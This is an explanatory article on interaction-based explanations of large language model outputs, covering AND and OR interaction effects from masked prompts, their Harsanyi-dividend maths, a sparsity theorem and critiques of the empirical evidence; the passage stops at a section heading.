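# Interaction-based explanations of large language model outputs and reasoning

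## What does it mean to explain a model's answer by combinations of words?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It produces an answer by adding one token at a time, recalculating the probabilities after each addition. Interaction-based explanation traces the probability of an answer back to the words of the prompt. Researchers choose an answer, blank out many combinations of words in the prompt, and record how the model's probability for that answer changes. From these changes, they work out which words raised or lowered the probability, individually or in combination.

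The method's developers want to know what a model based its answer on, even when the answer looks right. An accuracy test does not show this, because it checks only whether the answer is correct. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, consider such tests inadequate for high-stakes uses because a model can reach a correct output on problematic grounds. In their legal cases, the score for the correct charge against one defendant depended partly on words about what another defendant did. A model that relies on such words may choose a different charge in a case where that other defendant acted differently. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, similarly criticize tests that vary a prompt slightly and check whether the answer stays the same, because an unchanged answer can hide large changes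 in how the words contribute to it.

### Masking words and scoring answers

Input variables are the units of the prompt that researchers keep or blank out. Each may be a token, a word or a phrase. The legal study treats "with an axe" as one variable. Qin and colleagues use whole words because models split words into tokens differently. For example, Llama-2-7B splits "Elements" in two, while Qwen3-8B has a single token for it. Ten variables, each kept or blanked out, give 1,024 versions of the prompt, and every further variable doubles that number. To limit the number of versions, researchers often choose only the informative words as variables and leave the rest of the prompt in place as background.

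Masking a variable means replacing it with something that should carry no information while leaving the other words in place, so that "He is a green hand" becomes "He is a ___ hand". The filler may be a special token reserved for this purpose in the model's vocabulary, or a fixed baseline value that replaces the word's embedding, the list of numbers by which the model represents it. No filler is perfectly neutral. Qin and colleagues point out that a patch of zeros in an image appears as a black dot, which a network can respond to. They prefer a mask token for text, though a sentence with half its words missing is still very different from ordinary prose.

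The experimenter records one number, the output score, for each version of the prompt. Most studies use the log-odds of the chosen answer, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gives that answer divided by the probability it gives everything else. A score of zero means an even chance, and each additional point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If the answer has several tokens, the score is the sum of their log-odds, each calculated given the answer's earlier tokens. Log-odds suit explanations that add up contributions because they have no upper limit, whereas a probability cannot exceed one. The chosen answer is often the model's own first choice, whether or not it is correct. In that case, a word that raises the score helped produce the model's answer, even if that answer is wrong.

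### Why one number per word is not enough

The best-known way to divide a score among words is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide the proceeds of a game among its players. A word's Shapley value is the change in the score when that word is added to the words already present, averaged over every order in which the words could be added. The Shapley values of all the words add up to the score of the full prompt minus the score of the fully masked prompt.

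That is a fair way of sharing credit, but it loses track of how words work together. Imagine a prompt with two input variables and three different models, each with a score of 0 when both words are missing and 4 when both are there:

| Words left in the prompt | Each word counts separately | Only the pair counts | Either word is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First word only | 2 | 0 | 4 |
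| Second word only | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Shapley value of each word | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The bottom row is the same for all three models, although they respond to the words quite differently. Masking one word at a time and measuring the drop doesn't solve this problem. Each word appears to contribute all 4 points when the effect requires both words, and nothing when either word is enough.

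An interaction-based explanation lists the joint effects of words separately from their individual effects. When two words have an effect only together, that effect is called an AND interaction. The standard example in the literature is the idiom "green hand", meaning a beginner. In "He is a green hand", neither "green" nor "hand" relates to beginners by itself, but together they raise the score of the word "beginner". Masking either word removes that contribution entirely.

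In an OR interaction, either word is enough to produce the effect. Suppose a model reads "She is happy and excited" and is asked about her mood, and the output score is the log-odds of the answer "positive". Either "happy" or "excited" alone makes the full contribution to the score, so adding the other word changes nothing. The contribution disappears only when the experimenter masks both. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) therefore describe OR interactions as redundant or substitutable evidence in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*.

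Every interaction has an interaction effect, a signed number that it adds to the output score. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the words "laws", "of" and "motion" form an AND interaction with an effect of 0.41 on the answer "acceleration". On a log-odds scale, this effect multiplies the odds of "acceleration" by about 1.5. Interactions overlap, so "laws" may contribute alone, as part of this trio and in other combinations. The formulas for the effects ensure that the score of the fully masked prompt plus the effects of all interactions equals the score of the full prompt.

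The order of an interaction is the number of input variables it contains. The words "force" and "mass" form an interaction of order two, and the five words in "laws between force and mass" form one of order five. Although "interaction" usually implies more than one thing, a single word counts as an interaction of order one, so single words and combinations can be counted the same way.

With ten input variables there are about two thousand possible AND and OR interactions, too many to read. Researchers call an interaction salient if the size of its effect, regardless of sign, exceeds a threshold. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, set the threshold at 2 percent of the average difference between the full and the fully masked score. The average number of salient interactions per input ranged from about 10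 to about 79 across the image, language and 3D-shape networks they tested. The researchers chose the threshold, and a lower one would make more interactions count as salient.

Positive effects can also offset negative ones, which is called cancellation. The final score doesn't show how much cancellation occurred. A score of 4 may come from two effects of 2, or from effects of 30 and −26. Lou and colleagues measure the share of the effects' total strength that remains after cancellation. They interpret a small share as a sign of noise, because such interactions are strong individually but contribute little together.

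All of these quantities come from the prompts and the model's output scores. The method measures how the score changes when words are masked. It does not examine the model's internal components, unlike mechanistic interpretability, which studies what individual neurons, or circuits of connected components, do inside a network. Zhang and colleagues attribute interactions to the network as a whole, not to particular neurons. Two models with entirely different internals would therefore receive the same explanation if their scores agreed on every masked version of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues also concede that AND and OR interactions are only one possible way to describe a network's behaviour, and that the description is not fully equivalent to the function the network computes.

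### From players to words

Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, trace the arithmetic behind AND interactions to a 1963 work by the economist John Harsanyi on cooperative games, in which players form coalitions and each coalition earns a payoff. A coalition's Harsanyi dividend is what it earns beyond what its members bring in individually and in smaller groups. If Ann alone earns 1, Bob alone earns 2 and the two together earn 7, the pair's dividend is 4. When this is applied to a neural network, the input variables are the players and the output score is the payoff. The words left unmasked in an input form a coalition, and the dividend of a set of words is its AND effect.

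Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, made this translation in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*. The group had previously worked with other game-theoretic measures. The paper also uses a result of Harsanyi's that explains the bottom row of the table above. If each coalition's dividend is split equally among its members, a word's Shapley value is the sum of its shares. An effect of 4 that belongs to "green hand" as a unit thus becomes 2 for "green" and 2 for "hand", which no longer shows that the effect depended on both words.

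The group first worked with many kinds of networks, most much smaller than today's language models. Ren and colleagues found that between 10 and 100 interactions were usually enough to approximate such a network's scores on the masked versions of an input. They called the interactions "concepts" and "causal patterns", but specified that "causal" referred to the relation between a network's input and its output, not to causes in the world the data describe. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023), a short technical note, added OR interactions. Its example is a film review containing "boring and disappointing", where either adjective is enough to make the verdict negative.

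The word "concept" implied more than the definition supported. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, acknowledged that there was no solid guarantee that interactions correspond to meaningful concepts, and tested how far they behave like them. Chen, Lou and colleagues observed that nobody can define a human concept mathematically. Recent papers mostly use the terms "interactions", "inference patterns" or "phrase patterns". "Interaction" is the safest of these, because the calculation yields a set of words and a number, and any meaning a reader finds in the set is an interpretation.

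Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Can the Inference Logic of Large Language Models be Disentangled*, were the first to apply the method to a large language model. They thought such a model might rely on far more complicated combinations of words because it has so many more parameters, or on cleaner ones because it is trained more thoroughly. They tested OPT-1.3b, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, which is tiny by present standards. They had it write sentences on physics, medicine, art and other subjects, took the text up to a certain word, and used the log-odds of that word as the output score. They replaced masked words with a padding token, which models use as filler.

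As in the older networks, only a few interactions per sentence had a noticeable effect. One sentence about force and mass ended in "as described by Newton's laws of", and the model continued with "motion". "Laws" alone contributed 5.99 points to that choice and "Newton's" alone 3.73, while the pair added 1.10, enough to triple the odds. In a sentence about the brain, which the model continued with "chemical", the words "electrical" and "and" together contributed 4.82 points. The combination of those two words with "through" subtracted 2.37, cancelling part of the pair's effect. "Electrical and" is hard to interpret as a concept, but it makes sense as a cue that a second adjective is coming.

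Shen and colleagues also wanted to explain mistakes, and they gave two examples. In the first, the model said that Isaac Newton was born in "the village of Newton", when he was born in Woolsthorpe-by-Colsterworth. The name "Newton" in the prompt contributed 6.26 points to this error, about four times as much as the next-largest interaction. The second was a riddle that says Mike's mum has three children, names two of them as Luis and Drake, and leaves the model to name the third. The model answered "Drake", with 6.94 points coming from the word "Drake". When the researchers removed a line break before "Mike's", the model answered "Mike". For the Newton error, they could only suggest that the model had not learned from biographies. The interactions identify which words contributed to a mistake, but those words have so much influence because of the model's training, which can't be examined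 by masking words in a prompt. Two examples are also too few to show how often the method would find the fault.

The evidence for the method comes largely from people who helped to build it. Zhang's group is still the centre of this research, and Zhang is the corresponding author of most of these papers. Wen Shen, lead author of the 2023 study and a former co-author of Zhang's, now works at Tongji University, also in Shanghai, where Qin and colleagues wrote their paper on reworded prompts. Other institutions have also contributed. Zhang's group carried out the legal study with researchers from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, Zhejiang University and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. The Beijing institute and the firm UniDT took part in the work on fine-tuning by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, and Lou and colleagues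 include researchers from the Eastern Institute of Technology in Ningbo and Chongqing Normal University.

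## How are AND and OR interactions computed from a model's outputs?

The calculation starts from a list of output scores, one for each masked version of the prompt. If the answer is a single token to which the model gives probability p, its score is

v = log( p / (1 − p) )

where log is the natural logarithm. A probability of 0.9 gives a score of 2.2, and a probability of 0.01 gives −4.6.

For an answer with m tokens, y_1 to y_m, the score of a prompt x is a sum:

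v(x) = Σ_{t=1…m} log( p_t / (1 − p_t) ), where p_t = p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

Here p_t is the probability the model assigns to the answer's t-th token, given the masked prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. Suppose the answer is "Intentional Injury" and each word is one token. To find p_2 for a masked prompt, the experimenter appends "Intentional" to the prompt and measures the probability that "Injury" comes next. The experimenter supplies the earlier tokens because masking might make the model begin its answer differently, and every masked prompt must be scored on the same answer.

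This sum differs from the log-odds of the whole answer when the answer has more than one token. If the two tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, the score is 0 + 2.2 = 2.2, but the probability of the complete answer is 0.45. A score of zero therefore means an even chance only for a single-token answer. Long answers also tend to contain tokens that are almost certain given the earlier ones, and each of these raises the score. This doesn't change the interaction effects if the token is equally likely under every masking, because it then adds the same constant to every score and the constant cancels out. Zhang and colleagues define their score for whole answers but calculate interactions only for the first token of the response.

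Researchers also have to decide which answer to score. Qin and colleagues score the correct one. Chen and colleagues score the correct label for sentiment classifiers, but for the language models LLaMA and OPT-1.3B they score the model's most probable next word.

### The effect of words that work only together

Let N be the set of all input variables, and let x_T be the masked input that keeps the variables in T and masks the rest. The full prompt is then x_N, and the fully masked prompt is x_∅. If AND interactions alone are to explain the score, the effect of a set S is

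I_AND(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} v(x_T)

The sum runs over every subset T of S, including S itself and the empty set, and |S| is the number of variables in S. The score for T is added if T leaves out an even number of the variables in S and subtracted if it leaves out an odd number.

For a single word, the formula gives the score with only that word present minus the score of the fully masked prompt. For two words, it gives the score with both present, minus the score with each one alone, plus the fully masked score. The fully masked score is added back because each single-word score already includes it, so subtracting both removes it one time too many.

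In the "green hand" example, the output score is the log-odds of "beginner". The scores below are invented.

| Words left in the prompt | Score | AND effect of exactly these words |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | none |
| "green" | 0.2 | 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 |
| "hand" | 0.1 | 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 |
| Both | 1.5 | 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 1.2 |

Most of the score comes from the pair's effect, 1.2. Adding "green" raises the score by 1.4 when "hand" is present and by 0.2 when "hand" is absent, and the difference between these gains is also 1.2. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* points out that the same reasoning works for larger sets. The effect of three words is the pair's effect with the third word present, minus the pair's effect with the third word absent. A negative three-word effect may therefore mean only that the third word weakens a pair that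 still favours the answer.

### Why the effects reproduce every score

In the example, the effects 0.2, 0.1 and 1.2 add up to 1.5, the score of the full prompt. If "hand" is masked, only the effect of "green" remains, and 0.2 is again the right score. This holds for any number of input variables. For every set T,

v(x_T) = Σ_{S⊆T} I_AND(S)

where the effect of the empty set is simply v(x_∅). This property is universal matching: to get the score of any masked input, add up the effects of all the sets whose words are still there.

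The proof is a matter of counting. Replace each effect on the right-hand side with its definition, which leaves a long sum of scores v(x_L), where each L is a subset of T. The score v(x_L) appears once for every set S that contains L and lies inside T. Each such S consists of L plus some number m of the k variables that are in T but not in L. There are C(k, m) ways to choose those m variables, and each choice carries the sign (−1)^m. The coefficient of v(x_L) is therefore

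C(k,0) − C(k,1) + C(k,2) − … + (−1)^k C(k,k) = (1 − 1)^k

which is zero whenever k is at least 1. Only L = T is left, where k is 0 and the coefficient is 1, so the whole sum equals v(x_T).

The proof holds for any list of 2^n scores, even random numbers, so universal matching alone can't show that a model reasons by means of these interactions. The formula is also the only one that matches every score, because the fully masked score determines the effect of the empty set, the one-word scores then determine the one-word effects, the two-word scores determine the two-word effects, and so on.

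### The effect of words that can replace each other

AND effects can describe any pattern of scores, but sometimes clumsily. In "She is happy and excited", suppose the score of "positive" is 0 when "happy" and "excited" are both absent and 1 when either or both are present (these numbers are again invented). The AND effects are then 1 for "happy", 1 for "excited" and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the pair.

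The −1 corrects for counting the same evidence twice, but a reader could easily take it to mean that being both happy and excited counts against a positive mood. More synonyms make this worse. If any one of k words is enough to produce the effect, expressing it takes 2^k − 1 separate AND effects, which is 7 for three words and 31 for five.

An OR interaction expresses the same pattern with one number. If OR interactions alone are to explain the score, the effect of a set S is

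I_OR(S) = −Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} v(x_{N\T})

Here N\T means all the input variables except those in T, so T is now the set of masked words. For a single word, the formula gives the drop in the score when only that word is masked. For two words, it adds the two scores with only one word masked, then subtracts the score with neither masked and the score with both masked. In the example, "happy" and "excited" each have an OR effect of 1 − 1 = 0, and the pair has an effect of 1 + 1 − 1 − 0 = 1.

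An AND effect is computed by adding the words of S to a prompt where every other input variable is masked, while an OR effect is computed by removing the words of S from a prompt where every other input variable is present. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), an earlier version of the legal study, shows that if "present" and "masked" exchange meanings, the OR formula becomes the AND formula with its sign reversed. The counting proof therefore also applies to OR effects, so masking some words removes exactly those OR effects whose words are all masked.

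With both kinds of interaction in use, universal matching becomes

v(x_T) = v(x_∅) + Σ_{S⊆T, S≠∅} I_AND(S) + Σ_{S∩T≠∅} I_OR(S)

The last sum covers every set that has at least one word in T. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* illustrates this with a robbery case in which only "took" and "smartphone" are unmasked. The AND interaction between "took" and "smartphone" counts towards the score because both words are unmasked. The OR interaction between "his" and "smartphone" also counts, although "his" is masked.

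### Dividing the score between AND and OR

When AND and OR interactions are used together, the scores can't determine their effects uniquely. Ten input variables yield 1,024 scores, but there are 1,023 possible AND effects and 1,023 possible OR effects, so infinitely many combinations of effects reproduce the scores exactly. Chen and colleagues give an example with five variables, in which three AND interactions and one OR interaction describe a function as well as six AND interactions do.

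The solution in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* is to divide every score into a part for AND interactions to explain and a part for OR interactions to explain. In the notation of later papers,

v_and(x_T) = 0.5 v(x_T) + γ_T

v_or(x_T) = 0.5 v(x_T) − γ_T

Each masked input has its own number γ_T, which moves some of its score from one part to the other. The two parts always add up to v(x_T), so universal matching holds whatever the values of γ. The formulas for the effects stay the same, except that each now uses its own part of the score:

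I_AND(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} v_and(x_T)

I_OR(S) = −Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} v_or(x_{N\T})

A computer then searches for the γ values that minimize the sum of all the effects' absolute values. The table shows three possible settings for the "happy" and "excited" example. In each, γ is 0 for the fully masked prompt and has the value in the left column for the other three prompts. The effects are listed for "happy", "excited", and both words together, in that order.

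| γ | AND effects | OR effects | Sum of absolute effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |

The single OR effect has the smallest total strength. For "green hand", the same rule selects AND effects: the three AND effects have a total strength of 1.5, whereas describing the same scores with OR effects alone would take effects of 1.4, 1.3 and −1.2, with a total strength of 3.9. The rule can't decide between AND and OR for a single word's effect, but the label makes no difference there because both kinds of effect apply exactly when the word is present.

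Minimizing the sum of absolute values tends to push small effects to zero, while minimizing the sum of squares would not. In the "happy" and "excited" example, a mixture of one quarter AND and three quarters OR has a smaller sum of squares than the single OR effect (0.75 against 1), even though it uses four effects instead of one. Statisticians use absolute values for the same reason in the lasso, a method for fitting a model with few terms, and several of these papers call their loss "LASSO-like".

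The rule also affects how much cancellation an explanation contains. Universal matching fixes the signed sum of all the effects at the full score minus the fully masked score. If positive and negative effects offset each other, their absolute values add up to more than that difference. Minimizing the total strength therefore means minimizing cancellation, so any cancellation a study reports is what remains after this minimization.

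Chen and colleagues justify choosing the shortest description by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. That is a reasonable way to choose, but it rests on an assumption about explanations that no one has measured in the model. Every setting of γ fits the masked scores equally well, so those scores can't show that the shortest description is closest to what the network does.

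The search also does not always find the same interactions. Chen and colleagues ran it twice on a sentence from a set of film reviews, using BERT, an older language model, as a sentiment classifier. The two runs differed only in their starting values of γ, yet only 21 percent of the 100 strongest interactions from each run overlapped. They attribute this to different local minima with similar losses. However, the effects depend linearly on γ and a sum of absolute values of linear functions is convex, so every local minimum of this loss is a global minimum. The two runs must therefore have reached equally good solutions or stopped before reaching one. In either case, the interactions found in a single run may depend a good deal on the starting values. To address this, Chen and colleagues analyse several models together and favour the interactions the models share.

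### The procedure in order

Researchers first choose the input variables, usually about ten. In the legal study, two senior legal experts chose ten informative phrases per case, and the team checked that masking all ten would substantially change the judgment. Without this check, the scores for the full and fully masked inputs might be nearly equal, leaving little difference to explain. For multiple-choice questions, Qin and colleagues use the words of the question and its options as variables and leave the surrounding template ("Answers:", "A.", "B." and so on) unmasked. One question, about which of four animals does not lay eggs, has 13 such words, which gives 8,192 masked inputs and 16,384 possible interactions.

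The next step is to choose a baseline value to represent masked words. Qin and colleagues prefer a mask token for text, while Zhang and colleagues replace the embeddings of masked words with a fixed vector.

*Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* trains the baseline vector that replaces masked words, choosing the values that yield the sparsest interactions. This shortens the explanation, but part of the sparsity then comes from the choice of baseline, which affects every score except the full prompt's. If the baseline happened to resemble "sad", masking "happy" would lower the score of "positive" by more than the loss of "happy" alone would, and the calculation would attribute the whole drop to "happy".

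The experimenter then runs the model on all 2^n masked inputs and records the score of the chosen answer each time. The remaining steps are arithmetic on these scores. Zhang and colleagues report that calculating all the interactions for one input takes 30 to 50 seconds on average.

The search for γ usually starts from zero, with every score divided equally between AND and OR, and ends when further changes barely reduce the total strength. Most versions learn a second set of numbers at the same time, a small noise term δ_T for each masked input. The division of the score becomes

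v_and(x_T) = 0.5 (v(x_T) − δ_T) + γ_T

v_or(x_T) = 0.5 (v(x_T) − δ_T) − γ_T

The noise term is there because the formulas magnify small irregularities. An effect of order k adds and subtracts 2^k scores. Chen and colleagues show that if each score has an independent random error with variance σ², the effect has an error with variance 2^k σ². With a typical error of 0.05 points per score, the typical error is about 0.07 points in a one-word effect but 1.6 points in a ten-word effect, which is as large as many effects researchers would want to interpret.

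The δ term removes small variations in the scores that would take a great many extra effects to reproduce. Calling these variations "noise" is imprecise. Chen and colleagues describe them as tiny signals that AND and OR interactions cannot model, but AND effects alone can match any set of scores exactly. The technical note that introduced δ describes it more directly as a trade-off between faithfulness and conciseness.

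To keep the trade-off small, each study caps δ at a fraction of the difference between the scores of the unmasked and fully masked inputs. The cap is 5 percent in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, 2 percent in Chen and colleagues' work and 1 percent in Zhang and colleagues'. Universal matching is then approximate. If the difference is 10 points, the interactions may miss the score of any masked input by up to 0.5, 0.2 or 0.1 points, respectively.

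The last step is to keep only the salient interactions, which are those whose strength exceeds a threshold. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 5 percent of the strongest interaction's strength. Qin and colleagues rescale the strengths for each input so that the weakest is 0 and the strongest is 1, then keep everything above 0.1. Since the weakest effect is usually close to zero, this threshold is roughly 10 percent of the strongest interaction's strength. Zhang, Ren and Lou use a 2 percent threshold that is not measured against the strongest interaction, so counts of salient interactions from different studies are not directly comparable.

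Weak effects can also add up. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* analyzes an assault case that SaulLM-7B-Instruct, a language model trained on legal texts, judged correctly. The 50 strongest of its 2,048 interactions had an average strength of 0.078 points, and the rest averaged 0.005. Multiplying these rounded averages by the number of interactions gives a total strength of about 3.9 points for the top 50 and about 10 for the rest. Many of the weak effects probably cancel out, so omitting them may change the predicted score very little. But the paper calculates its share of reliable effects from the salient interactions alone, which excludes the weak effects that made up most of the total strength in this case.

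## Do the interactions show how the model really reaches its answer?

The method's developers claim that interactions add up to the model's score, and they also describe interactions as the model's "primitive inference patterns", the elementary pieces from which it builds an answer. Lou and colleagues require such patterns to reproduce the score accurately, make sense to a reader, and be few in number. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, also expect the same patterns to recur across inputs of the same category. Chen and colleagues accept interactions as faithful only if they also recur across models trained for the same task.

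Accuracy is the easiest of these requirements to meet, and it proves the least. Interactions match random scores as exactly as they match the model's score on every masked input. The match is therefore weak evidence for the conclusion Qin and colleagues draw from it, that interactions make up the model's internal logic. A match using only a few dozen effects would be more surprising. With ten words and independent random scores from a normal distribution, roughly two thirds of the 1,023 possible AND effects would exceed 5 percent of the strongest one. If a language model has far fewer effects above that threshold, its scores have some structure that random scores lack. Most of the developers' case therefore depends on sparsity.

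### The sparsity theorem

Ren and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect few salient AND interactions in a well-trained network. Their theorem has three conditions:

1. Interactions among more than M words have no effect, where M is smaller than the number of words, n.
2. On average, the score rises as more words are left in the prompt, although particular words may lower it.
3. Masking some of the words does not make the score collapse.

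To make the third condition precise, let ū(m) be the average gain in score over the fully masked prompt when m words are left, taken over every choice of m words. There must be a positive number p such that, whenever m′ is no larger than m,

ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p ū(m)

If p is 1, prompts with half of the words keep at least half of the gain on average, and if p is 1.5, they keep at least 35 percent. A small p means that the model keeps much of the gain when words are missing.

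The condition implies that the gain from a full n-word prompt is at most n^p times the average gain from a single word, or about 32 times for ten words and a p of 1.5. The AND effects add up to the gain from the full prompt, so the condition also limits their sum.

A limit on the sum is not yet a limit on the number. Let A_k be the signed sum of all effects of order k, and let η_k be the share of their total strength that remains after cancellation. Dividing the size of A_k by the size of η_k gives back the total strength. If a salient effect has a strength of at least τ, then R_k, the number of salient interactions of order k, satisfies

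R_k ≤ |A_k| / (τ |η_k|)

Ren and colleagues show that under their conditions A_k grows roughly as n^p, with a correction to the exponent that depends on the scores, while the number of possible interactions grows much faster, as 2^n. They measured p at about 0.9 to 1.5 in language models, so for ten words n^p is between about 8 and 32. The count also depends on the threshold, the average gain from one word and the amount of cancellation, so n^p alone does not predict it.

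Cancellation is the weak point of the theorem. The inequality for R_k holds for any table of scores, and none of the three conditions prevents η_k from being tiny. For example, suppose a model meets all three with ten words, M set to 9 and no five-word effects. Of the 252 masked prompts that keep exactly five words, 126 then have their scores raised by 3 points and the other 126 have theirs lowered by 3. Every average and the ten-word effect stay the same, so the model still meets the conditions, but each of the 252 five-word interactions now has an effect of 3 or −3.

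Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their bound becomes much looser when positive and negative effects nearly cancel, but they argue that salient interactions remain a small minority as long as the uncancelled share is not exponentially small. Real models may well meet this condition, but that is a further assumption, so whether interactions in language models are sparse has to be measured.

### What the measurements show

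Ren and colleagues tested OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B, a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. They took the first 1,000 sentences from SQuAD, a collection of Wikipedia passages with questions, and cut each one off just before a meaningful word, which the model had to predict. Ten words in each sentence served as input variables. They counted an interaction as salient if its strength exceeded 5 percent of the strongest one's.

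| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that meet the second condition | 90% | 85% | 87% |
| Average salient interactions where they do | 29 | 51 | 30 |
| Average salient interactions where they don't | 43 | 80 | 66 |
| Average upper bound from the theorem | 198 | 293 | 184 |

These counts are between 3 and 8 percent of all possible AND interactions, far below the two thirds that random scores would give. The bound is about six or seven times the actual number. Interactions are also fairly sparse in sentences that break the second condition, so the theorem can't fully explain the sparsity. The counts vary a lot between sentences. For OPT-1.3B, the standard deviation was 52, larger than the average of 29, so some sentences must have had many more salient interactions than the average.

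The researchers' choice of sentences probably made the second condition more likely to hold. They discarded sentences for which the model predicted an uninformative word such as "the", and those for which the full prompt scored less than 1, 2 or 3 points (depending on the model) above the fully masked one. A sentence whose score barely rises when its words are unmasked is more likely to break the condition.

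For the first condition, they report high-order effects close to zero, but they had already removed "noise" of up to 4 percent of the difference between the full and fully masked scores. Small irregularities grow with the order of an interaction, so removing them pushes high-order effects towards zero. When they compared the bound with the actual counts, they set M to 9, which excludes only one of the 1,023 interactions, the one with all ten words.

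Some tasks do not produce sparse interactions. Ren and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether a sequence of ten binary digits contains an odd number of ones. It answered correctly on all 1,000 training sequences, but p was between 9.9 and 19.7. The rule is simple, but expressing it takes many AND interactions. Suppose the score is 1 for an odd number of ones and 0 for an even number, and masking turns a one into a zero. A sequence of ten ones then has 1,023 nonzero AND effects: 1 for each digit, −2 for each pair, 4 for each trio, and so on up to −512 for all ten.

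Ren and colleagues respond that telling odd from even is not a typical classification task and involves no inference patterns. This seems too quick a dismissal for language models, because people also use them for arithmetic and programming, where changing one symbol can change the whole answer.

Researchers have also measured sparsity directly in newer models. Lou and colleagues tested 12 combinations of a model and a dataset, with 20 prompts for each, using models that included Qwen3-8B, LLaMA3-8B, Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B. When they sorted the interactions by strength, the strength dropped steeply and soon approached zero in every case. Both they and Zhang and colleagues put the usual number of non-negligible interactions at 50 to 150 per prompt. With ten words there are 2,046 possible AND and OR interactions, so this is about 2 to 7 percent.

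The curves may exaggerate how sparse the interactions are for a single prompt. Lou and colleagues pooled the interactions from all 20 prompts and divided each strength by the largest in the pool, so one prompt with an unusually strong interaction makes the interactions in all the others look weak.

Qin and colleagues tested how well the strongest interactions reproduce the model's scores on all the masked prompts. They plotted those scores against sums of only the top 3 or 5 percent of interactions, and describe the error as "minimal" without giving a figure. For a 13-word question, the top 3 percent is about 490 interactions and the top 5 percent about 820. That is far fewer than the 8,192 scores, but still much too many for a person to read as an explanation.

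Zhang and colleagues measure error as the sum of the interactions minus the model's score, divided by the difference between the full and fully masked scores. They tested Llama2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on texts labelled by emotion, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on legal data, and Gemma-3-4B on general instructions. In all four cases, the errors clustered around zero. This result is partly guaranteed, because the cap on the noise term keeps the error within 1 percent if the sum includes every effect. It supports sparsity only to the extent that the sum leaves out weak effects.

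In these tests, the interactions reproduce the scores that the researchers used to calculate them. Predicting the scores of masked prompts that played no part in the calculation would be a harder and more convincing test. Lou and colleagues also note that the cost of the method kept them from testing larger models or the leading closed ones.

The evidence that interactions make sense to readers consists mainly of examples, and some make more sense than others. Lou and colleagues found that "strong" and "spatial" together added 0.87 points to the word "variation", and the three words look like a phrase the model might have learned. They also found that "virtually" and "Virginia" together added 0.19 points to the token "min", which is harder to interpret.

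Ren and colleagues give an example of an interaction recurring across inputs. In a network that recognizes 3D shapes, the light and front wheel usually had a positive joint effect across different motorbikes. Ren and colleagues also argue that if interactions did not recur, a network would have to encode an enormous number of them. It is not obvious that a language model with billions of parameters couldn't do so. Qin and colleagues found that most salient interactions in language models changed considerably when only the formatting of the prompt changed.

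### More than one sparse description

Even if a short list of interactions reproduces the scores, another equally short list may do so too. This problem doesn't arise when researchers use only AND interactions. If a function adds a fixed amount to the score exactly when certain words are all present, the AND formula gives that amount to that set of words and zero to every other set. Ren and colleagues list this among the formula's basic properties. The formula also recovers the right amounts for any sum of such functions.

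Adding OR interactions removes this guarantee. For example, if two words each add 2 points independently, the score is 0 with neither word, 2 with only one and 4 with both. The natural description is two single-word effects of 2. However, an AND effect of 2 and an OR effect of 2 for the pair would give the same scores, because only the OR effect counts when one word is present, and both effects count when both words are present.

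Both descriptions fit every score, and each has two effects with a total strength of 4. Minimizing total strength therefore can't distinguish them, even though the words work independently in one and interact in two different ways in the other. A search that starts from an even split between AND and OR would settle on the single-word effects here, but only because of that starting point.

Chen and colleagues consider this kind of ambiguity unavoidable in real networks, because nobody can write down the true division between AND and OR. They appeal to simplicity and also look for interactions that several models share. This can filter out accidents of a single search, but it doesn't show that a particular model uses the shared interactions. It could also miss a faulty pattern peculiar to one model, which is still part of how that model reaches its answers and which someone checking the model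 would particularly want to find.

The sparsity theorem doesn't settle the question for OR interactions either. Chen and colleagues argue that it extends to them because an OR interaction is an AND interaction with "masked" and "present" exchanged. The theorem's three conditions must then also hold after the exchange, so masking a single word would have to lower the score by at least a certain share on average. When words can replace one another, masking one of them may not lower the score at all. The values of p that Ren and colleagues report are for the original condition, in which words are added to a masked prompt.

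### What the model sees when words are missing

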